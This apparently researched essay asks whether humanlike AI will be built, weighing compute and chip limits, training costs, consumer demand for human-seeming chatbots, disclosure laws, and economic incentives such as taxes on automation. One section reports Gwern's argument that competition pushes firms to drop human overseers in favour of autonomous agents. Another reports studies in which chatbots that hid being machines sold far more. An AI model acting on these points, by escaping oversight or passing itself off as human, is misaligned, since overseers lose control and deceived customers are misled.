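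GPT-6 Astra shows how badly the old formula now predicts ability. Its training took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 47 times GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵. With α at 0.153, 47 times the computing would cut the reducible error by a factor of only 1.8, so Astra should pass for a person over a text less than twice as long as GPT-4 could. Nobody could have predicted from this that Astra would solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems.

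Lockwood argues that the original scaling laws failed and that the industry kept the name by applying it to new laws for reasoning and reinforcement learning. In May 2026 he doubted that anyone would have a reason to build an even larger generation of computers. Four months later OpenAI released Astra, which came from its largest training run yet. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, 400,000 more chips are due to start running soon. OpenAI evidently still sees a need for large computers despite better methods, although Lockwood would say that companies ordered many of these machines years ago and now have to find a use for them.

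### Have chips stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks this growth is about to end. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he says that every calculation happens in a physical place and needs data that may be somewhere else, but that many people discuss AI as if computing were abstract. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they do much less for the efficiency of moving data. A designer could easily fit far more arithmetic units onto a chip, but memory could not supply numbers fast enough to keep them busy.

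Dettmers believes that graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing, peaked in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory and shorter numbers. Chips have gone from 16-bit arithmetic to 8-bit and then 4-bit, and his own research suggests that going further would bring only trade-offs. He expected the remaining gains from arranging chips better in racks and data centers to run out in 2026 or 2027.

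This matters because, under the scaling laws, each equal step in performance requires multiplying the amount of computing. Dettmers says that while chips improved exponentially, they offset this growth and kept the cost of each step roughly steady. Without better chips, the cost multiplies with each step too. In December 2025 he estimated that scaling could continue for one or perhaps two more years.

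Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Fu argues that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Large training runs often achieve only about 20% of the chips' top speed, and finished models often run at less than 10%. He also calls models a lagging indicator, because those on sale in 2025 were trained on older chips in smaller clusters.

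Fu's figures show room for improvement, but not for very long. Going from 20% of top speed to 100% would multiply the useful computing by five. According to Our World in Data, the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes 13 months. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training could perhaps add another factor of two.

Dettmers seems to overstate how completely chip progress has stalled. At a price of $30,000, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does about 3.3 times as much computing per dollar as its V100 of 2017, an improvement of about 27% a year. But training runs have grown far faster, so developers have mostly had to buy more chips. Lecture slides that the computer scientist John Hennessy presented at Stanford in 2026 show demand for computing growing about twice as fast as GPU performance. Developers have to make up the difference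 by running more chips for longer, which takes more power and money.

Astra's release shows that a larger run could still produce a much better model in 2026, as Fu expected. But it also fits Dettmers's claim that further progress would need far more hardware, and the two years he specified are not over, so the release does not settle the argument.

Fu and Dettmers agree about more than their titles suggest. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Fu says that AI agents can already help write the specialised programs that make GPUs efficient, and Dettmers urges people to use agents or be left behind. Dettmers also argues in his essay that human brains have reached the limit of what our bodies can feed, and that digital computers are close to a similar limit. Even if he is right, a limit that brains have reached cannot by itself prevent a machine from matching them.

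### The physical minimum

Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. In the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, hippke argues from this limit that one euro of energy will buy only about 10²² FLOP. Hippke adds that if intelligence also rises more slowly than computing, each improvement could become too expensive.

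Current chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. An H100 draws about 700 watts at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would be using more than 200,000 times the minimum. Most of the excess comes from the way real circuits work, including the energy they use to move data, so engineers may never get close to Landauer's figure. At hippke's price, though, the energy for Astra's training would cost only about €94,000.

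Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, even at present efficiency. Astra's training would have cost about $2.6 billion at $3 an hour for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with chips running at 30% of their top speed. If it had used H100s at full power, the electricity would have cost about $60 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 2% of the total.

Even with enough money, getting enough power to one place can be hard. Lockwood describes a Microsoft design that uses 450 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of average US electricity use. In 2024, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from Situational Awareness, forecast that by the end of the decade a single training cluster would cost more than $1 trillion and need more than 20% of US electricity production. That cluster would need over 200 times as much power as Microsoft's, and utilities take years to build power stations and transmission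 lines.

One commenter on hippke's post gave the example of a gifted 20-year-old, whose brain has used only about 3 megawatt-hours of energy in its life, which would cost about $300 at the same electricity price. Hippke objected that the brain started with a design in its DNA that had evolved over millions of years.

### One lifetime or all of evolution?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used both of these comparisons to estimate the computing needed for human-level AI. Cotra's lifetime anchor is the computing one person's brain does while they grow up. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is 10²⁴ FLOP over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor is the computing that all nervous systems did while ours evolved, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If that took a billion years, all living animals combined averaged about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

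The forum post *On AI and Compute* suggests two other milestones, 18 and 300 years of one brain's activity. The 300-year milestone allows for the extra practice that the Go program AlphaGo Zero needed compared with a top human player. The table converts all these amounts to dollars at the price just described.

| Amount of computing | FLOP | Cost at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| One brain for 18 years | 6 × 10²³ | $1.6 million |
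| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ | $2.8 million |
| One brain for 300 years | 9 × 10²⁴ | $26 million |
| GPT-6 Astra's training | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | $2.6 billion |
| Text predictor with 2 billion times GPT-4's computing | 4 × 10³⁴ | About 1,000 years of world output |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | Almost 3 billion years of world output |

Astra's figure is the largest known, but it is an estimate, and about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's data have no figure, including many of the newest. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* also explains that operations on long and short numbers count equally. Some of the growth in training computing therefore comes from switching to simpler arithmetic.

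Neither problem is large enough to affect the comparison with a lifetime. Astra's training used 940 times Cotra's lifetime anchor. Even if the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the training used more than nine times the computing a brain does in a lifetime. Yet Astra makes mistakes at ordinary office work that an employer would not accept from a person. With present methods, then, a lifetime's computing is not enough to make a machine that can do everything a person can.

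At the other extreme, nobody could afford to reach the evolution anchor, which would require Astra's training to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴. But the anchor is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because it includes the nervous systems of countless worms and insects, most of which contributed nothing to human intelligence, and assumes that engineers would search as blindly as evolution did.

A human-level machine could need almost any amount of computing between Astra's training and the estimate for evolution, a range of 14 factors of ten, or less than Astra if somebody finds a better method. We can still estimate how much computing would be unaffordable. If the world were willing to spend $10 trillion on training one system, about a tenth of a year's output, it could buy about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP today at the assumed price, or almost 4,000 times Astra's training. If computing per dollar improved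 by 40% a year, the same money would buy about 3 × 10³³ FLOP in twenty years. A human-level machine that needed 10³⁰ FLOP would therefore be expensive but possible, while one that needed 10³⁶ would be unaffordable for a very long time.

These prices are for a single run, and developers may need many attempts to discover what to train. A hundred runs the size of Astra's would cost $260 billion. Developers reduce this cost by testing ideas on small models and using scaling laws to guess which will work on large ones. Lockwood says they also prefer to use more chips for less time, so that they find out after a few hours, rather than several weeks, that a run has gone wrong. But small, quick experiments will not find an ability that appears only in very large models, or only after months of experience in a job.

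### How long can spending keep growing?

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At an annual rate, the quarterly figure is about 92 times the 2023 total, which means spending grew a little more than fourfold a year. Both figures include computing used to serve customers, so they overstate what Anthropic spends on developing new models. The growth rate happens to be almost the same as the long-run growth rate of the computing used to train AI models.

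Growth of 4.3-fold a year cannot last long. At that rate, Anthropic's spending would rise from $40 billion a year to about $170 billion after one year and $740 billion after two, and would exceed the world's annual output within six. Faster growth has ended before. CSET's *AI and Compute*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the computing used by leading models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than 11-fold growth a year. If that pace had continued for the eight years since 2018, today's largest runs would be about 2,700 times bigger than if they had grown 4.3-fold a year.

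Once spending stops growing faster than the economy, developers will depend mainly on better chips and algorithms for progress. At 4.3-fold a year, the computing power used for training grows tenfold in about 19 months. If it grew only because a dollar bought 40% more each year, the same increase would take almost seven years. If no one has built a human-level machine before spending slows, the yearly chance of building one might fall.

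Better algorithms would make the slowdown less severe. Enthusiasts often count them as if they were extra chips, using the term "effective compute". Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* includes an argument that AI's effective compute will grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 by the end of the decade. Better algorithms do not need more power stations, but researchers need the same chips to test them, so slower growth in computing could slow their work too.

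### Is it now a question of how much?

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, thinks money has already replaced time as the main obstacle. In an interview from around the end of 2024, he said the better question was "how much until AGI?", and that anyone with enough money for computing could build AGI immediately. Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long* reports that he meant enough money to buy all the computing in the world.

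Nobody can test the claim that a human-level machine would cost too much to develop without knowing its price. Even with enough money, developers can't buy more chips than factories have made. Windows Central compares the claim with a plan attributed to Sam Altman to spend $7 trillion over many years on 36 chip factories and additional data centers, though OpenAI denied having immediate plans on that scale.

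At the assumed price, $7 trillion would buy about 2,700 times as much computing as Astra's training used. Using all of it for text prediction, with α at 0.153, would cut the reducible error to a little under a third of its original value. The same amount of computing might be far more than enough for a method that could learn a job as people do, but researchers would first have to find such a method.

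## Do buyers want machines that resemble people?

Companies will pay to develop a human-level machine only if they expect somebody to buy what it does. A customer can value the work without caring whether the machine resembles a person. Resemblance can also be valuable in itself, but it matters whether the customer knows they are dealing with a machine. A machine can sound human, with a warm tone or an occasional "um", even when everyone knows what it is, but it can pass as human only if people don't know.

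### Why assistants are easy to spot

Companies generally train their assistants to say that they are AI and to give quick, tidy, well-informed answers, all of which gives a machine away. In Jones and Bergen's games, GPT-4.5 passed for the person in most games only when it had a persona prompt. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing how much they knew. A customer who wants a contract checked has no use for such mistakes, so making an assistant better at passing for a person would often make it a worse product.

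Most people also recognize an AI assistant without being told. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted briefly with a chatbot about a political issue. Afterwards 98–99% said they had talked to an AI, even in the group that had not been told. They probably recognized it by its polished, fact-filled replies.

People seem willing to pay more for help with work than for emotional support. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents, and the median answer was $8.99 a month for support at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support. These are survey answers rather than purchases, and a median doesn't show whether a few people would pay a lot for companionship.

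The newest consumer AI products compete mainly on getting things done. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). An agent does not need to resemble a person to book a flight, though it does need access to a calendar and a credit card.

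### Companions

Companion services come closest to selling resemblance to people. Character.AI offered thousands of AI characters, which many users treated as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. In 2026 it settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide, and in October it filed for bankruptcy, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

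Character.ai said it had found a buyer for its app, brand and AI models at just over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million for a package that includes a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. Both deals depend on a court hearing on December 7 and 8, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

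The price doesn't show how much, if any, of the fall from $1 billion to $32 million came from weak demand for artificial friends, because the company had other problems that could have lowered it. The company was bankrupt and under investigation in several places when the buyer bid for it, and 42 state attorneys general had tried to block the sale of its users' chats. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

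The accounts show that many people wanted to try a companion, but not that they would pay for one. The winning bid was about $1.50 per American account. Still, the buyer raised its offer from $10 million, and the company says the service will continue under its new owner, so somebody expects to make money from it. The case is better evidence about risk than about demand, because when a product works by getting people attached to it, the attachment can lead to lawsuits as well as revenue.

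### Sounding human

A warmer manner can make people use a chatbot more, even when its abilities stay the same. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 9,586 new users of Agnes AI one of two versions for 18 days. Both used the same model, but one was warm and empathetic while the other was brief and neutral. People with the warm version exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages and created 12.3% more files, such as images and reports. The effect depended on the topic of the user's opening message.

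| What the user came for | Rounds of messages in the first session | Number of later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| To get a task done | No significant change | +12.2% |
| To socialize | +16.0% | +49.4% |
| To learn about something | +15.9% | No significant change |

Warmth mattered most to people who had come to talk, though it also brought people with tasks back more often. Li and colleagues measured use, but not payment or profit. The company has to pay for the computing that each extra message uses. In the first session, the people who had come to talk did not produce significantly more files.

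Friendliness can also put customers off. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people react when a company's AI representative makes small talk. In the first, with 386 people, small talk lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 standard deviations. People did not expect it from a machine and found it awkward. They minded it less when it was relevant, as when an assistant in a coffee machine shop asked how they liked their coffee instead of bringing up the flu season. The participants were judging written dialogues, so real shoppers might react differently.

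*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which a Chinese freight company's voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech made conversations 24.9% longer and drivers 10.1% more likely to intend to accept the job. These human habits also helped when the chatbot had said it was a machine, so the benefit did not depend on deceiving drivers.

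In job interviews, machines seem to have an advantage because they differ from people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel think this is because the AI's interviews varied less than people's and drew out more useful information.

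eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that applicants found the AI voice "significantly less natural", yet nearly four in five of those who had a choice picked the AI, perhaps for convenience. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, which would reduce the savings. The employer, who buys the system, got better results without a more natural voice, though such a voice might please applicants.

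### Passing as human

In a study by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), *Machines vs. Humans*, chatbots sold far more when they did not disclose that they were machines. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots were as effective at selling as proficient workers and four times as effective as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

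Customers thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it identified itself as a chatbot. The effect was weaker among customers with experience of AI, and when the chatbot did so later in the call. The calls followed a tight structure, so the chatbot had little chance to change a sceptical customer's mind.

The effect was much smaller for the freight company, where identifying the chatbot at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. A driver who needs a load has a reason to keep listening, unlike someone who gets an unexpected sales call, so the difference does not prove that people have become used to machines.

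Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that labeling a chatbot's messages as AI-generated did not meaningfully reduce their persuasiveness. The chatbot argued for a policy, and people's support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When the notice also revealed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and had instructions to hide this, support rose by only 6.3 points.

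Almost everyone in that experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no information, and the experiment can't show how people would react to learning that a supposed person was a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. If that holds more widely, a campaign gains little by disguising its chatbot as a person.

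Fraudsters have a strong reason to want machines that pass as human, because their victims often have to believe in a particular kind of person, such as a lover or a relative in trouble. Bergen says many people would like to use bots to get others to share their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. But fraudsters can write a persona prompt for a model that somebody else paid to develop, so their demand probably does more to spread imitation than to fund research into it.

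A digital double, a model that stands in for a particular person, has a harder task. If it answers messages in its owner's name, it has to convince people who know the owner. An agent that sends email might be more useful if it could do this, but it would need to make the decisions its owner would make, in addition to copying the owner's style. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested predicted individual people's answers poorly.

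### Wanting a real person

Many customers say they want a human, which is different from wanting a machine that seems human. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87% said that companies using AI for customer service must offer a way to reach a person, though half said that AI made the service easier. Metrigy, another research firm, found that 84.7% of 503 consumers preferred a human agent. When assured that the AI would solve their problem, 80.1% still did, so most had reasons besides doubt about the AI's competence.

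Status may be another reason. *Human Is Gold* (Tatavarthy, Martuza and Thorbjørnsen, 2026) reports three experiments with airline and bank customers. Gold and platinum members reacted worse to chatbots than basic members did, even though the service had the same result. In NHH's *Chatbots make even VIPs feel like "just another customer"*, Tatavarthy calls talking to a human "the new status symbol". A more humanlike chatbot would not satisfy customers who want to feel important enough that a company pays a person to answer them.

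However, the company chooses the system, and it also considers cost. The car rental company Hertz sends half of its phone calls through AI voice agents and has cut its cost per call by more than half, according to Fortune's *Almost 80% of Americans Prefer Human Agents* (2026). About 40% of consumers say they would pay extra to avoid AI agents. If they really would, companies could sell human service as an upgrade and leave everyone else with AI.

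People make similar claims about creative work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for something made by a human than by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people rated the same painting or piece of music lower when they thought a machine had made it. The usual explanations are that people value the maker's effort, experience and connection to the work.

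But buyers don't always act on this preference. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market in simple computer games with 1,025 participants. People designed some games by instructing an AI coding agent, and another AI designed others by instructing the same agent without human help. Buyers then named the most they would pay to play a new game instead of a basic one, under rules that gave them an incentive to answer honestly.

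In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by the AI and 37 cents for games designed by humans. Games by creative professionals also did worse than the AI's. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. If buyers cared much about having a human designer, telling them should have shrunk this gap much more. But the human designers had an AI write their code, and people play these games for only a minute or so, so the studies are a weak test of the demand for a handmade chair or a novel.

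Music gave a different result. In 2024, the economists Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement played pop and electronic dance songs to 1,248 German-speaking listeners, who generally couldn't tell the human songs from the AI ones (*When Music is Made by AI*, 2026). Without labels, the listeners slightly preferred the AI songs and would pay as much for them as for the human ones. When told that AI had composed a song, they liked it less and would pay less for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of this effect (*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*). In the researchers' earlier experiment, which used only electronic dance music, the AI label did not lower ratings. Perhaps pop listeners care more about who is singing.

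When buyers pay extra for human work, a seller can earn that premium with a perfect machine imitation only by hiding that a machine made it. A higher premium therefore increases the reward for deception.

### Laws against passing

Lawmakers have begun to limit that kind of deception. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make clear that people are dealing with AI, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Companies whose systems were already on the market and generate text, sound, images or video had until December 2 to meet a separate duty to mark the output, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

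California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots. If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing it was human, its operator must clearly disclose that it is not. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test and exempts chatbots used only for customer service. Operators must also file annual reports from July 2027, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. The separate California AI Transparency Act requires disclosures in AI-generated content. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the state moved the act's compliance date to August 2, 2026.

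Under the Californian test, a company must give notice once the imitation becomes convincing. But neither that law nor Article 50 stops a company from making a chatbot sound human. It can still use the filler words that worked on truck drivers, as long as it also says that the caller is a machine. Criminals will ignore the rules, so the laws mainly reduce what honest companies can earn by passing machines off as people.

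### Should a machine seem to have feelings?

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, even where the law allows it. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Suleyman (2025) describes "seemingly conscious AI" as a system whose memory, apparent empathy and emotional responses would convince people that it has experiences. He fears that people would believe this so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. In a newspaper version, *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, he calls the debate about whether AI can really be conscious a distraction, because the illusion is enough to cause the harm.

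In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, Suleyman proposes "AI that only ever presents itself as an AI" and does not claim to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer, or to want to live on its own. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's CEO of artificial intelligence believes advocating for rights, model welfare* quotes him as writing that such behaviour "will arise only because some may engineer it".

Yet he also calls its arrival "inevitable and unwelcome", according to TechRadar's *AI that seems conscious is coming*. Both statements can be true only if somebody will always have a reason to build it. The Agnes AI experiment suggests a commercial reason, since people who came to socialize returned for 49.4% more sessions when the chatbot was warm. A company that followed Suleyman's advice might lose those users to one that didn't.

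Someone who thinks an AI might have feelings could object that Suleyman's rule would hide the evidence. If developers train a machine never to mention suffering, we cannot learn from its silence whether it suffers. Suleyman's argument is about the effects on people, so it does not address this objection.

The case for human-like interfaces rests on more ordinary benefits. People already know how to hold a conversation, so they can use these interfaces without training. In the Agnes AI experiment, people who had come to learn something created 18.7% more files in their first session with the warm version. Some people may also want a companion even though they know it is a machine.

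Suleyman accepts some of this, since he wants AI to be a helpful companion. His rule allows a friendly tone but not a claim to be lonely. Memory is harder to classify, because an assistant that remembers last week's work is more useful but also feels more like someone who knows you.

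## Do profits or the goal of AGI decide which machines get built?

Suleyman's advice is useful only if companies can choose what kind of AI to build. Many people who expect human-level machines think companies have no real choice, because such machines would be so profitable that somebody is bound to build them. Others think the pursuit of profit will lead companies to build machines unlike human minds, and that if anyone builds a humanlike one, it will be because the people who run the laboratories wanted to.

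The table gives short names to three hypotheses about what drives the work.

| Hypothesis | What decides which machines get built | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Customers pay for particular tasks, so nobody needs a single humanlike mind | Many specialized systems that do limited jobs |
| Autonomy | The most profitable machine can do any job without supervision | Revenue from general systems that work alone for longer and longer |
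| Mission | Founders want AGI and want to get there before their rivals, and revenue pays for the attempt | Laboratories that give up revenue when it competes with AGI research |

More than one can be true. A company might follow its founders' aims for ten years and its customers' wishes for the next ten.

### Many services instead of one mind

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the fullest case for the services hypothesis in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes AI systems as products of research and development that customers use to get tasks done. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can increasingly do that work too. If one of the services on offer is building new services, a customer who needs something that no existing system does can order a system that does it, and the collection can grow until it covers nearly everything people want done. Drexler calls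 this "comprehensive AI services". In his slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he says that "comprehensive" plays the same role here as "general" does in AGI.

Drexler argues that AGI agents, which pursue goals of their own across many fields, "offer no compelling value" because customers need machines for particular tasks. A law firm, for example, might order a system that translates contracts into Finnish, and later another that checks them against Finnish tax law. It would never need a single machine that could do both and also work in unrelated fields. Drexler expects AGI agents to become easier to build, but only once AI services can already do what people would have wanted the agents for.

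Drexler also argued that the best way to get broad abilities is to combine systems that each do one thing well. Language model developers have mostly done the opposite. They train one large model on nearly everything and then adapt it, partly because even translating contracts requires knowing a lot about the world. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can write programs, prove theorems and play games. But Drexler allowed for systems that have broad knowledge and do a narrow task, and companies do sell their models as services, such as OpenAI's Codex for programming and Dots for errands. The services hypothesis describes these products fairly well, but not the models they run on.

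The argument is weaker when customers can't say which tasks they want done. An investor who tells a machine to make as much money as possible leaves the machine to decide what to do. Drexler thinks competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions like this.

### Taking people out of the loop

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition gives developers a very strong reason to build agents, which are AI systems that act on their own. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one but leaves the driver to decide. Gwern calls systems of this kind tools.

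One advantage of agents is speed. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, automating the rest can make the job at most 1/h times faster. Suppose an analyst takes nine hours to write a report and a manager takes one hour to check it. If a machine writes the report instantly, the job takes one hour instead of ten, and a better machine won't make it any faster unless the manager does less. Gwern's example is automated share trading. If a human overseer causes half of the delay, the firm can at most double its trading speed while it keeps the overseer, and competitors without one will beat it.

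People can also become the main source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where players consult chess programs, people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The cost of checking gives developers another reason to aim for autonomy. If a model succeeds 40% of the time and each attempt costs $30 to check, checking adds $75 to the cost of each successful result. Customers would pay much more for a model that needed no checking. But an employer who stops checking too soon will pay for hidden mistakes like the one in Astra's experiment at Epoch AI. Developers therefore have to make a model reliable before they can profit much from making it autonomous.

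Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose which examples to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to try next. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has learned when not to act. Reasoning models and coding agents, which learn partly by trying things, fit this argument well. But they also depend on knowledge they gained from predicting text they did not choose.

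In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that machines that replace people will eventually outcompete machines that help them. A cleaner with a vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They think the same is true of almost every job.

The robot they imagine is humanoid, but any shape would do if the robot needed no supervision. The autonomy hypothesis therefore predicts that machines will match humans in capability and, once prices fall far enough, in economic terms, but it doesn't predict that anyone would mistake them for people.

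### The Turing Trap

Many economists think that the direction of technology is a choice. They use the term "directed technical change" for the idea that inventors put their effort where they expect the largest rewards, so prices, taxes and beliefs affect which technologies people develop and how quickly.

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) applies this idea to AI that imitates people. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine can replace them, and come to depend on whoever controls the machine. When AI instead extends what people can do, they can still insist on a share of the value it creates. Brynjolfsson also thinks that extending human abilities creates far more value in the end, because it leads to new products and services. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automated every job of the time, including weaving, pottery and chanting over the sick.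 The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine.

He thinks three groups have too much incentive to automate. Researchers like a clear target, and human performance provides one. Executives find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign the work around a new ability. Policymakers tax wages more heavily than investment.

*The Turing Trap* acknowledges that humanlike AI could greatly raise productivity and help us understand our own minds. The Greek example depends on the inventor automating a fixed list of jobs. A machine that matched people at research could also help invent the medicine, much as Astra has helped to prove theorems. This weakens the claim that imitation creates less value, but it doesn't answer the concern about bargaining power.

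Some researchers want AI development to have a goal other than humanlike intelligence. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a centre at the University of Cambridge, summarizes "The next Turing tests", an August 2026 article in *Science* by Jose Hernandez-Orallo, Stephen Cave and others. They believe that Turing's emphasis on humanlike intelligence still influences how people talk about AGI, even though few researchers use his test as a benchmark. They propose asking whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable, and whether society as a whole benefits.

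By these standards, a tutor that answered every question perfectly would do badly if its students stopped thinking for themselves. But finding that out might take years, whereas a developer can run a mathematics benchmark overnight. Developers will probably keep designing machines to do well on quick tests unless customers or governments ask for longer-term ones.

### How taxes can favor a machine

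*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that taxes took 25.5% to 33.5% of what American employers paid for labor. The effective tax on the return from software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

Taxing labor more heavily than software can make a machine cheaper for the employer even when it costs society more. Suppose a worker will do a job for $70,000 a year after tax, and labor taxes are 30%. The employer has to pay $100,000. Software that does the same job costs $400,000, loses $60,000 of its value each year, and has to earn investors a 5% return after tax, or $20,000. Before tax, the software therefore costs $80,000 a year, which is $10,000 more than the worker. With a 5% tax on the investors' return, it costs the employer about $81,000, which is still $19,000 less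 than the worker.

| Yearly amount | Worker | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $70,000 | $80,000 |
| Tax | $30,000 | About $1,000 |
| Cost to the employer | $100,000 | About $81,000 |

The employer saves about $19,000 by buying the software, but the government loses about $29,000 in tax, so together they are about $10,000 worse off. The worker loses nothing if $70,000 was just enough to make the job worthwhile, but a worker who would have accepted less also loses.

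Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. At those rates, the worker in the example would cost about $85,600 and the software about $87,300, so the employer would keep the worker. Most of the change comes from the lower labor tax. If the labor tax stayed at 30%, raising the tax on the software's return to 27% would add only about $6,000 to its cost, and the software would still be much cheaper than the worker.

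If governments can't change these rates, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo suggest a separate tax on automation of about 10%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. The economists say society would lose little, because firms gain little from automating tasks that a person can do at almost the same cost. In Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu says firms would still decide what to automate if the bias in the tax system were removed, but the system would no longer encourage "less-than-worthwhile automation".

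The tax advantage for equipment shrank for a few years and has since returned. The 2025 budget act permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (Brosy, 2025) estimates that the act lowered the effective marginal tax on corporate equipment by 8.4 percentage points and on research and development by 15.7 points. This brought the average rate on new investment roughly back to its 2018 level. However, a company that rents AI by the token doesn't buy equipment, so it benefits from the deduction only if AI companies pass on their tax savings on chips, though it still avoids the taxes on labor.

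Critics reject the argument for higher taxes on machines. The think tank ITIF (2020), responding to a related report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed its comparison of tax rates and its account of how automation affects jobs, and warned that taxing machinery more heavily would hold back wages. The economists see supermarket self-checkout machines as replacing cashiers without making anyone more productive. The Tax Foundation objects that this leaves out the useful work cashiers can do once they no longer run a checkout.

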